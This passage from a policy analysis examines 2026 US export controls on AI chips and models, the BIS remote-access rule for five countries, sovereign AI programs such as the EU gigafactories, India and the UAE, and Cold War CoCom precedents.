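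A loss of trust could matter more than lost sales in June. Fortune (2026) reported that the order had made customers see the need for fallback options, especially in Europe, and that more American companies were also talking about open models. Such talk doesn't show that customers will switch, and access returned before most of them had to act. A better test would compare American and foreign customers of Fable 5 after July 1. Both groups lost the model for the same 18 days, but only the foreign customers learned that they could lose access because of their nationality. If they moved more of their work to other suppliers than American customers did, and kept it there, the order itself would be the likely reason.

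## The November 2026 rule on five countries and remote access

On November 19, 2026, BIS brought into force the rule that companies had expected since the agency abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule 18 months earlier. Unlike the June order on Anthropic's models, which treated all foreign countries alike, the November rule names five countries. Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent company in the United States.

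The other main part applies worldwide. Exporters need a license for chips going to any data center that will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in D:5 countries or Macau. Most of these companies are Chinese. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the purpose is to stop Chinese companies from using third countries to rent chips they are not allowed to buy.

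### What 12 million TPP means

The license requirement for data centers starts when they provide more than 12 million TPP to such companies. The total size of the data center does not matter. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and a GB300, by the conversion that CSIS used for the 2025 caps, about 60,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 GB300s

Nvidia sells GB300s in cabinets of 72, so three full cabinets are enough to exceed the limit. A German data center with 50,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to a company in Shanghai without a license, but not 800.

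This limit is low. Even at full 8-bit speed, 760 H100s would need about two years to perform the 10^26 operations at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. BIS wants to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, which helps to explain why the limit is far below the size of a leading training cluster.

An operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing its chips between linked sites. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule adds together the processing performance of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance their workloads and copy data to one another as a single system. Suppose an operator rents Chinese customers 500 H100s in Malaysia and another 500 in Indonesia. Each site provides 7.9 million TPP, which is below the limit, but if the sites are linked, their total of 15.8 million is above it.

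A Chinese developer could still rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, giving it 7,000 chips without any operator exceeding the limit. The chips would be of little use for training one large model, because the ten clusters would have to exchange results constantly over slow connections. They would work much better for answering users' questions, which each cluster can do independently. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may train their models in China and run them abroad, according to a news site's summary of its findings (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026).

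### When an operator needs a license

BIS controls the movement and use of the chips. A seller needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that serves Chinese companies above the limit. BIS did not declare that renting out computing power is an export. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows the advice of 2009 and 2014 without fully reversing it.

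The requirement also covers later changes of use. Suppose a Spanish operator buys 1,000 GB300s to serve a Spanish bank. Two years later the bank leaves, and the operator wants to rent 300 of the chips to a Chinese company. Those 300 chips total 18 million TPP, so the operator needs an American license even though the chips don't move. An operator that had bought the chips secondhand and never dealt with an American exporter would also need one.

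BIS reviews these applications case by case. It generally presumes denial when a Chinese-owned company tries to buy the chips outside China, so the company has a better chance of renting them than buying them.

Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Those that miss the deadline "face future export restrictions". This threat is serious for an operator that needs new chips every few years, but weaker for one content to run its existing chips until they wear out. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier data centers "contestable", so an operator may also have grounds to argue that it has done nothing wrong.

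The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, because the Bureau of Industry and Security considers them less of a security threat. A Chinese shopping company can therefore rent thousands of chips in Malaysia to choose what its customers see. But those chips could also train a language model, so the operator has to know what its customer is using them for, which cloud customers usually prefer to keep private.

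### One set of tiers replaces another

The rule formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its worldwide license requirement, several of its exceptions and its control on model weights. It keeps an exception for companies that build chips into servers. It also restores the older license requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Leaving aside Chinese-owned buyers and the special list for the UAE, the result is roughly this:

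| Destination | License for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Most countries, including Germany, Japan, Poland and Switzerland | Not needed |
| Countries in D:1 or D:4 and not in a friendlier group, such as Saudi Arabia | Needed |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Needed, except for companies based in the United States |
| D:5 countries and Macau | Needed, and often refused |

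The 2025 rule would have put all five listed countries in the same tier as Poland and Switzerland. Polish and Swiss buyers now have the access their governments lobbied for, while Malaysian and Brazilian buyers, who needed no license before November 19, need one even for a single server. The new rule sets no national cap, so a large Malaysian operator could end up with more chips than the 2025 limits would have allowed if BIS grants enough licenses.

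The Commerce Secretary may add any country to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion". It may restrict imports from such a country, require new licenses, blacklist companies or downgrade the country's status. A government in the middle group therefore has to worry about what companies on its territory do, even if it has no part in their business.

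Being on the list also affects companies that design chips. When a factory makes an advanced logic chip for a designer that BIS has not approved, the factory must presume that the chip is a controlled AI chip until someone shows that it isn't. The November rule leaves fewer ways to show this if the designer is in a country that needs a license for AI chips. A start-up in Singapore that designs an advanced processor for cars could therefore have more trouble getting it made in Taiwan than a similar company in Switzerland would.

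### The evidence of diversion

BIS gives one reason for choosing the five countries, a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Much of the public evidence of diversion comes from SemiAnalysis. Its *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel and colleagues, 2026) estimated that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. At 1.5 kilowatts per chip, that would be about a million H100s, or a smaller number of newer chips.

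The estimate comes from a commercial database, but *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) supports it with public trade statistics. The value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records the country it ships to. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, only China's figures show it as trade between Taiwan and China.

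The gap includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. SemiAnalysis used prices to distinguish these from AI servers. Servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers, and the price rose sharply in 2026. SemiAnalysis estimates the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. If every server cost $400,000 and held eight AI chips, that would be about 27,500 servers and 220,000 chips, consistent with the "hundreds of thousands" that an industry source mentioned to Reuters in May.

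This is good evidence that many AI servers went to China through the two countries, but weaker evidence of how many went illegally. Customs records give a price but not the model of chip, and some AI chips could lawfully go to China, including H200s with a license and weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules. SemiAnalysis leaves these specially designed chips out of its 1.5-gigawatt estimate, but an average price isn't enough to show that none of the servers contained them.

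The evidence for Singapore is mostly about particular companies. In early 2025, its prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that had passed through Singapore to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials also suspect a Singapore company, Megaspeed, of diverting Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned the week before BIS issued the rule, after admitting to a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. He had returned by early December.

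*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal probably affected the timing, but officials were reportedly planning to restrict Malaysia and Thailand as early as July 2025. On November 12, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

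The choice of countries is open to two criticisms. Brazil is far from the Asian supply routes, so trade through Malaysia and Indonesia does not explain its inclusion, and BIS's summary gives no separate reason for it. SemiAnalysis believes the largest source of reexported chips is the United States itself. If so, a list of five foreign countries misses much of the problem, and smugglers who lose their route through Malaysia can still use the one through the United States.

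Stan reports a different complaint, about who wrote the rule. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written it and directed BIS to issue it. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," said a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. This is a practical problem for foreign governments, because the BIS officials who answer their questions may not be the ones who chose the countries or who can remove them from the rule.

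### How a country might leave the list

BIS's summary of the rule describes how a country can be added to the list and how BIS might punish it for tolerating evasion, but it does not describe any reforms that would get a country removed. To interpret "higher than normal," a government would also need to know which countries BIS considers normal and how it measures them.

Malaysia tried the most obvious reform in July 2025, shortly after reports that Washington might restrict it, when its trade ministry began requiring a permit and 30 days' notice to export or transship American AI chips. Singapore's prosecutions also showed some willingness to act, but both countries were still put on the list. SemiAnalysis's price data suggest that the trade through Malaysia grew after the permit requirement began, so American officials could reasonably want to see enforcement before they reward a new law.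 The listings therefore don't prove that the two countries' steps were useless.

Enforcement is hard for these governments partly because it would cost them business. *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026) attributes part of the region's success to its neutrality. The region has attracted billions of dollars in pledged investment from both American and Chinese companies, and Chinese customers could use American chips there. Malaysia can police Chinese customers and lose some of this business, or leave them alone and risk a lower status.

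The Gulf states offer another model, since they bargained for their access. Qatar reached its agreement four days after the November rule took effect. Singapore has the money to propose something similar, but BIS listed it even though it was already a founding signatory of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group. Brazil, Indonesia and Thailand would find a Gulf-sized investment harder to finance.

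BIS could remove a country with a rule that took effect immediately, like the one it used to raise the UAE's status. The five governments have no published standard from which to predict when BIS would issue such a rule.

### A local operator and its American neighbor

Consider two companies that are building data centers beside each other in the Malaysian state of Johor. One is Malaysian and the other is a subsidiary of an American cloud company. Each wants 10,000 H100s:

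| | Malaysian operator | American cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the chips | License needed | No license, but regular reports to BIS |
| Replacing or adding chips | License needed | No license, but regular reports to BIS |
| Renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | License needed | License needed |
| Building the same data center in Germany | No license needed | No license needed |

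Both companies need a license to serve large Chinese customers, but the American company can get chips sooner and with more certainty. If each chip earns $2 an hour and the Malaysian company's building is ready but its license takes three months, it loses about $44 million in revenue. The American company could sign up the customers in the meantime. A bank choosing between them may also prefer the American company even if the Malaysian one already has its license, because the bank will want more chips in later years.

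A Japanese or German company in Johor is in the same position as the Malaysian one, because the exemption covers only American companies. But the Malaysian company could build in Germany, or in most other countries, without a license. The 2025 rule would have restricted it in both Malaysia and Germany. The new rule therefore gives local operators a reason to expand abroad while American companies expand in Malaysia.

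For this reason, total investment may be a poor measure of the harm to Malaysia. Oracle, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have together announced about $17 billion of investment there, and their chip purchases are exempt. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, announced about $2.1 billion in 2024. The boom could continue with mostly American owners. Malaysia would still get construction work, tax revenue and nearby computing power, but its own companies would own less of that computing power.

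### Stopped shipments and stalled projects

Companies reacted within days. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a press report cited in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations* (2026). Nanos and colleagues write that Dell and Supermicro, two large server makers, reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. Banks have put loans for related projects on hold.

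A complete halt would go further than the law requires. The rule allows licensed sales and sales to American companies, and some shipments already in transit could arrive until December 21. Companies had warned BIS about this kind of over-compliance after the 2022 controls. It is understandable here, because BIS had just issued the rule and Congress was examining Nvidia's sales in the region. The reported halt did not include Brazil.

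AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule. The figure combines delayed projects, which may recover completely after a three-month wait for a license, with canceled ones, which are lasting losses. Two weeks after the rule took effect, many of the companies probably did not know whether their projects were delayed or canceled.

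The early reactions show who gained by buying chips before the rule. A Malaysian operator with local customers benefited from buying early because it can keep using the chips it installed in 2025. Operators that had signed Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. For them, buying early was a mistake unless they can get a license or find other customers.

Selling the chips will not be simple either. A sale to another Malaysian company is a transfer within Malaysia and needs a license. A sale to an American company in Malaysia doesn't need one, so American cloud companies may be able to buy the chips cheaply. The operator could also ship the chips to a buyer in a country such as Germany, but its building would then be empty.

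### What could still change

BIS issued the November measure as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, but BIS can revise it after reading public comments. Comments are due by January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the 12 million TPP limit and the method of adding linked data centers together to be important subjects in the comments. An operator with Chinese customers has to apply for its license by February 17, four weeks after comments close, so it will probably have to decide whether to apply before it knows whether BIS will change the limit.

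Congress may add further restrictions. Wen reported in November that lawmakers were trying to put several export control measures into the annual defense bill, which Congress was still considering in early December. Lawmakers often use this bill to pass measures that might fail on their own, because Congress passes one every year.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give BIS authority over remote access to data centers both in the United States and abroad. The November rule regulates remote access through controls on the chips, and it applies to data centers abroad. As Nanos and colleagues point out, a Chinese company can still build a data center in the United States and use it from China. A Malaysian operator therefore needs a license for a service that a data center in Texas can provide without one.

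SemiAnalysis expects the bill or something similar to advance, though it warns that badly designed restrictions could damage American interests. For operators in the five countries, the bill could remove an unfair advantage that their American competitors have. It would also let BIS restrict these operators even if they don't need new chips. An operator that planned to keep its Chinese customers and run its existing servers until they wear out could no longer count on doing so.

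## What countries built to reduce their dependence

Governments outside the United States can try to need American permission less often, and many now run "sovereign AI" programs, in which a state builds or pays for its own data centers, models or datasets. Commentators often treat these programs as a lasting effect of American controls. If the commentators are right, the programs would pass the behavioral test, because governments kept starting them after BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule.

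### What the Sovereign AI Index counts

The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) counts such projects outside the United States and China. To be included, a project must have the stated aim of treating domestic AI as a strategic asset, and a government must support it with both a formal document and money or something else of value. If the budget is public, the government's share must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset. The count starts in December 2022.

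By mid-2026 it included about 185 projects in 67 countries, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). The main figures come from the August update, CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*:

- The United States and China have 90% of the computing power for developing and running the most advanced models. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, puts the American share at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%.
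- The UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of disclosed spending, and the ten largest spenders for about 90%.
- About 63% of infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those have an American one. Roughly half of these projects therefore have a known American partner.
- Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects.

The spending figures combine announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent, so the UAE's and Japan's share is a better measure of what they plan to build than of the computers they have running.

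The figures for foreign partners are a minimum, because a project that has not chosen its chips cannot yet disclose a chip supplier. For example, a planned $97 million supercomputer in Galicia, Spain, lists only Spanish and EU partners and does not specify its chips, which will very probably be American. The rise since April in the share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner, from 31% to 37%, is therefore weak evidence of growing independence.

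### The EU's gigafactories

On July 30, 2026, the EU invited bids to build up to seven AI "gigafactories". Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that four sites must have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000 each, for a minimum of 600,000 if all seven are built. The EU puts the total investment at €30 billion, two-thirds of it private.

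Most of the public money for the EU's AI gigafactories is not yet certain. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the EU will promise to buy computing time, worth up to 17% of the cost of a site's computing equipment, instead of paying for construction. The participating states must at least match that amount. The EU has committed €1 billion so far, and another €4 billion depends on its budget after 2027.

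The private owners have to find other customers for the rest of the capacity. The tender lets them sign up global cloud companies, whose services "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". Amazon or Microsoft could therefore become a major tenant of a building meant to make Europe less dependent on them.

The chips will also be mostly American. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to european.cloud (2026). EU buyers generally need no license for these companies' chips today, though the worldwide license that BIS drafted in early 2026 would have changed that. American law also limits whom the gigafactories can serve. Under the November 2026 rule, a gigafactory would need a license to rent Chinese companies more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s, even though its owners and building were European.

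None of this capacity exists yet. Agence Europe reports that officials expect to choose the winners in early 2027 and that sites should start operating within 18 months of signing, with about 25,000 chips each at first. EuroHPC JU, the EU body in charge, has already extended one of the two bid deadlines to February 2027 because some governments had not finished their budget procedures (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026).

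### India's models and the UAE's cloud

India has concentrated on models that serve its own population. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes Sarvam, a government-supported developer whose models are meant to cover all 22 of India's national languages. Rural patients use them to consult doctors over WhatsApp. India controls the training data, the finished models and the rules for using them, but as of early 2026 American companies had supplied all 38,000 GPUs in the national computing facility. India's PARAM supercomputers also depended on foreign processors in the 1990s.

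India's newest large machine will depend on the United States and the United Arab Emirates. In February 2026, G42 agreed to set up a supercomputer in India with the chip company Cerebras and a university in Abu Dhabi. Emirati investors will pay for it, the chips will be American, and Indian law will govern the data. Its planned speed is eight exaflops, or eight billion billion operations per second. That equals roughly 4,000 to 8,000 H100s, depending on the number format its builders used to calculate the speed.

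The UAE has reportedly spent $148 billion on AI at home and abroad since the start of 2024, and Emirati developers have published open-weight models, including Falcon and Jais. One of its flagship projects, the $3.5 billion Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, lets the emirate control where its government's data is stored, but it processes that data with American technology, using Oracle's cloud platform and more than 4,000 Nvidia chips.

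| Program | Under local control | Supplied by American companies | License for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Sites, operating rules, a share of the computing time | Most or all of the chips, perhaps some major tenants | Generally not needed |
| India's AI program | Language models, data, rules on use | All 38,000 GPUs, much of the commercial cloud | Not needed |
| UAE | Investment, Arabic models, location of government data | Chips, the platform of the government cloud | Not needed for the government and listed companies, but G42 has to requalify by April 2027 |

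### Training a model and running one

Training a leading model takes many thousands of chips working together for months. Running a finished model takes far fewer. A country that cannot afford the first may easily afford the second. Woodward and Rogoyski give rough costs for both:

| Purchase | Rough cost |
|---|---|
| Training one leading model in late 2027 | $1 billion to $3 billion |
| A cluster of 100,000 chips | $3 billion to $5 billion |
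| A one-gigawatt data center | Nearly $40 billion |
| Domestic capacity to run existing models for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Adapting an open-weight model to a national language or field | Less than $10 million per model |
| Testing models and training staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

The cost of training the leading models has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. But matching an older model gets cheaper, because better methods halve the necessary computation about every eight months. Two years allows three halvings, so a country could match the leading models of two years earlier with about an eighth of the computation.

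South Korea's A.X K1 shows the size of the gap. A group led by SK Telecom trained it from scratch on up to 1,536 Nvidia H200s for about 73 days. The model uses 33 billion of its 519 billion weights at a time and learned from about 10 trillion tokens. By the formula in the AI Diffusion Rule, counting only the weights in use, that comes to:

6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

This is one-fiftieth of the rule's 10^26 threshold. The group included a Korean chip designer, Rebellions, but trained the model on American chips.

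Smaller models can be good enough for particular jobs. Switzerland trained its Apertus model from scratch, and the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that it translates them better than one of Meta's Llama models, although Apertus is well behind the best models overall.

Running the largest open models domestically also takes some investment. Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for its Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. Those chips would cost $1.6 million at $25,000 per H100, the price implied by CSIS's estimate for the 2025 caps, before the building, electricity and staff. A national service would need many such groups, and a Malaysian ministry would now need an American license to buy even one of them.

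### Open-weight models as insurance

A government that has downloaded a model's weights can keep using them no matter what the developer or its home government decides. An order like the one that shut off Fable 5 in June would not affect a copy running in a ministry's own data center.

Most of these models still come from American companies. Of the 25 national model projects in the CNAS index that name the model they built on, 14 used Meta's Llama. Chinese models were almost absent before 2025, but projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the UAE now use Alibaba's Qwen. The UAE has done so while moving closer to the United States on chips.

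The United States and China could both become less willing to supply AI to other countries. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) writes that China is moving toward keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users. American officials are moving toward barring American agencies and companies from using Chinese models.

If China closed its future models, a Brazilian ministry would keep its existing copy, but that copy would slowly fall behind. An American ban on Chinese models wouldn't delete the copy either and might not apply to the ministry, but it could remove Chinese models from the American websites and cloud services through which many foreigners get them. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store the weights themselves and own enough chips to run them. This protects governments against a sudden cutoff, but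 they would still need new releases to keep the model up to date.

The protection is also weakest in cybersecurity, the field that prompted the June order. In July, British and American government testers asked Kimi K3 to exploit 41 known flaws in a widely used browser component. It never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. In a simulated company network, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have seen a smaller difference. Defenders who relied on Kimi K3 would still have a much weaker tool for finding flaws in their own systems.

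### How many chips Huawei could export

James Lewis of the think tank CEPA argues that the June order will push foreign customers toward China's open-weight models and cheap chips. His argument is stronger for the models, because Moonshot can let another country download Kimi K3 at almost no cost, while Huawei has to manufacture every chip it exports.

CSIS cited a projection of 1.8 million Ascend chips for 2025, which gives a rough idea of the limit on Huawei's exports. If Huawei had exported a tenth of them, foreign buyers would have received 180,000 chips, equal to between 50,000 and 145,000 H100s depending on the mix of models. That might have filled one large European gigafactory. Huawei has probably increased production since then, but American controls also increase demand for its chips inside China. The November 2026 rule increases that demand further by making it harder for Chinese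 companies to rent Nvidia chips abroad. Tighter American controls may therefore leave Huawei with fewer chips to export.

Sovereign AI projects show little sign of large Huawei exports so far. CNAS lists only four chip designers as partners in two or more projects, and all four are American (Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Cerebras). Some governments may be keeping Huawei purchases quiet because BIS warned about Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025.

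Huawei could still be a useful supplier for a small country. A government that only wants to run an open model for its ministries might need a few hundred chips, and Huawei could supply dozens of such customers without noticeably reducing its supply in China. It is much less able to replace Nvidia for a country that wants a gigawatt data center campus.

### Did the controls cause the spending?

Many of these programs build on work that began before the country tiers. In 2020, as DW notes, the EU set up the joint undertaking that is now running the gigafactory tender. The first controls on AI chips came two years later. India began its national AI program in 2024, before the AI Diffusion Rule.

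The CNAS count cannot show what would have happened without the controls. It begins in December 2022, which CNAS chose because OpenAI had released ChatGPT the month before. The United States had restricted chip exports to China in October 2022. Every project in the index therefore came after both events, and either event could have encouraged it.

Infrastructure projects began to increase more quickly in mid-2024, about six months before the AI Diffusion Rule, so the rule did not start the rise. Governments added 51 projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, so they were still interested after the tiers ended. The June 2026 order came too late to explain much of either figure.

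Tier placement also poorly predicts which countries spent the most. Japan, one of the two biggest spenders, was in the top tier in 2025, and so was South Korea, which has programs for computing, models and data. Neither was reacting to a low tier, though both may have feared American control in general.

Official statements are weak evidence that export controls led to these projects. CNAS includes a project in its index only if the sponsors state a strategic aim, so nearly every entry comes with a quotation about independence. A statement would be better evidence if it named a particular control and a decision that resulted from it. When the EU opened its tender, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen called computing power on this scale "a strategic necessity". AP (2026) linked the EU's urgency to several worries, including President Trump's attacks on European technology rules and Chinese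 limits on mineral exports.

The EU adopted the law behind the gigafactories at the beginning of 2026, according to Open Future, so the June order cannot have caused the program. The order could still affect the next budget. If officials increased the planned €4 billion and cited the June cutoff as the reason, that would be good evidence of such an effect.

India's figures are harder to interpret. The number of GPUs offered to its national facility nearly doubled between January and May 2025, but grew by only about 4,000 more by early 2026. This pattern could reflect either a rush to buy before the caps took effect or an ordinary purchasing program that placed its biggest orders first.

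The UAE is the clearest case of export controls changing a government's plans. It had tried to build its AI industry with both American and Chinese technology, but Joshi writes that this strategy "unraveled" after the 2023 controls. The UAE then reduced its use of Chinese technology and adopted American security standards. American pressure had a lasting effect, but it made the UAE more dependent on the United States.

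Researchers could test the effect of the tiers more directly by using the CNAS data on when governments announced each project to compare the 18 top-tier allies with the middle group before and after January 2025. If the number of projects grew faster in the middle group after the rule appeared, and the difference lasted after BIS abandoned it, the tiers would be a likely cause. They would also have to account for income, because poorer countries started later. All ten countries that entered the index in the first half of 2026 were lower- or middle-income economies.

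### Whether dependence has fallen or only moved

CNAS concludes that a country that builds a national data center to avoid American cloud companies "only shifts exposure from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another". The French developer Mistral, for example, borrowed $830 million from seven banks, none of them American, for a "sovereign" data center near Paris, and is filling it with 13,800 Nvidia GB300s, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

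This is a fair description of who supplies the technology, but it leaves out how quickly a cutoff would hurt. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 on the day of the June order, but a ban on chip exports would leave installed chips running. Suppose a government owns 1,000 chips, bought evenly over five years, and retires each one after five years. If it could buy no more, it would lose 200 a year and still have 600 after two years. In that time it could negotiate, find another supplier or move its less important work elsewhere. Its services would not stop immediately, though its chips would fall behind newer ones and repairs might become difficult.

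Woodward and Rogoyski make a similar argument for partial control, but call a weaker domestic model "a floor, not parity". The British government, for example, has committed £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030, but British users lost Fable 5 in June like everyone else. British computers could have run an open model for routine work but could not have supplied a replacement for Mythos 5.

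The policy writer Anton Leicht calls the drive for sovereignty a miscalibrated reflex that leaves countries on a "permanent periphery" (summarized in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). His argument is most persuasive against countries that spend billions trying to match the leading developers and still fall behind, but it is weaker against building a fallback for hospitals, tax offices and power companies, because that might cost a hundredth as much.

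A fallback like this works only if the people who depend on it can switch to it in time. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments regularly practice moving essential work from a hosted American model to an open one run domestically. A ministry that has stored the weights but never tried this could find, on the day of a cutoff, that its software works only with the American model.

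## Which historical comparisons hold

Analysts often try to predict the effects of the AI rules from older controls, such as the Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, the nuclear non-proliferation system and the encryption rules of the 1990s. Most of them are asking whether controls will hold back China. But the older controls also affected countries that were neither close allies nor targets, and those countries' experience is a better guide for Malaysia or Brazil than the Soviet Union's.

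### CoCom's lists and exceptions

At meetings in Paris in November 1949 and January 1950, the United States and its European allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep strategic goods from communist countries. It grew to 17 members, including Japan, and lasted until 1994. Lind and Mastanduno, in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, explain that CoCom was never formalized in a treaty because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc.

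CoCom's members kept a common list of controlled goods, including computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools. They all had to agree before an item was added or removed. In 1987 the U.S. National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* criticized the requirement for unanimity to remove an item. A single objection could preserve a control that the other governments no longer believed in, and they might then enforce it badly.

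A company could still ask for an exception. If a French manufacturer wanted to sell a listed machine to a civilian factory in Moscow, it applied to the French government. If the government supported the sale, it took the request to CoCom, where any member could block it. During the détente of the 1970s, members made thousands of requests a year. The United States submitted most of them, and other members suspected it of trying to reach the market first. The 1987 panel looked for evidence of this and found none.

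Even a country targeted by Cold War export controls could move to a different category. Galeev and Sastry note in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that China faced a stricter embargo than the Soviet Union in the 1950s because of the Korean War. By 1985, relations had changed enough that CoCom agreed to process exceptions for China faster, while it still allowed the Soviet Union no exceptions for goods under the general embargo.

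### How the neutral countries fell into line

Sweden and Switzerland refused to join CoCom because they considered membership incompatible with neutrality. Both made industrial goods that the Soviet bloc could no longer buy from CoCom members, and Czechoslovakia was already trying to buy embargoed goods through them. *No room for neutrality* (Jensen-Eriksen, 2019) uses archives from several countries to show how Washington brought both countries into the embargo anyway.

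In October 1950 Sweden agreed to stop reexports of Western strategic goods to the Soviet Union. The United States wanted more, so it limited and delayed Sweden's purchases of strategic materials. In June 1951 the American ambassador reached an unofficial agreement with Dag Hammarskjöld, then a senior Swedish official. Sweden gave assurances about reexports and said it would also avoid selling its own strategic goods to communist countries where possible. The ball bearing maker SKF, which had come under direct American pressure, restricted its sales more than its competitors in CoCom countries did.

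Switzerland offered to keep its strategic exports to Eastern Europe at their 1949 and 1950 level. This satisfied Britain and France, but the United States blocked many Swiss purchases until Switzerland agreed to a lower level in July 1951. The agreement was oral, so the Swiss government could keep describing its policy as independent.

Austria and Finland had less freedom to cooperate. Soviet troops occupied part of Austria until 1955, and Finland bordered the Soviet Union. CoCom governments worried that strict controls would damage both economies and push the two countries toward Moscow. They let Austria and Finland buy what they needed for normal peacetime use, but checked the shipments closely. American screening committees worked in Vienna and Helsinki, with quiet help from local officials.

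This arrangement had gaps. Austria liberalized its trade in December 1955 and could no longer monitor it closely. Finland helped stop reexports of Western goods but went on selling its own tankers and copper to the Soviet Union. The disagreement over such sales mattered less after CoCom removed many of those goods from its lists in 1954 and 1958.

Yugoslavia moved up the tiers fastest. After it broke with Moscow in 1948, CoCom treated it like Austria and Finland, and in 1951 the United States, Britain and France dropped most of their restrictions on it to support it against a Soviet threat. Like the UAE in 2026, Yugoslavia gained more from its strategic value than from its own export controls.

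American law later offered a more formal route. According to the National Academies in 1991, the law directed the President to certify countries that cooperated with CoCom if their export controls met certain standards. A government outside CoCom could therefore find out at least part of what Washington expected. The five countries that BIS listed in November 2026 have no such standards to work toward.

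### Where the CoCom comparison fails

The pressure on Sweden in 1951 resembles the pressure on Malaysia today. In both cases the United States restricted supplies to a third country to keep goods from reaching its target. But Sweden could make many strategic goods itself, so its refusal to cooperate could have ruined the embargo. Malaysia hosts and reexports advanced AI chips but cannot make them. It can offer Washington better enforcement but has no rival product to withhold from China.

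CoCom's other members could also restrain the United States, because nothing went on the common list without their consent. BIS can put Brazil on a list or take the UAE off one without any foreign government's approval. A country in the middle group can therefore gain or lose access much faster than it could have under CoCom.

Countries would also lose more trade by choosing sides now than they did during the Cold War. Lind and Mastanduno point out that trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about 10% of CoCom members' trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Southeast Asian countries that host both American and Chinese data center companies have a similar problem.

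Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons for the controls on China: the list of controlled goods will grow, China will find ways around the controls, and allies will quarrel over them. They have good evidence for the last two. A Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. The Japanese company refused at first, but agreed after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

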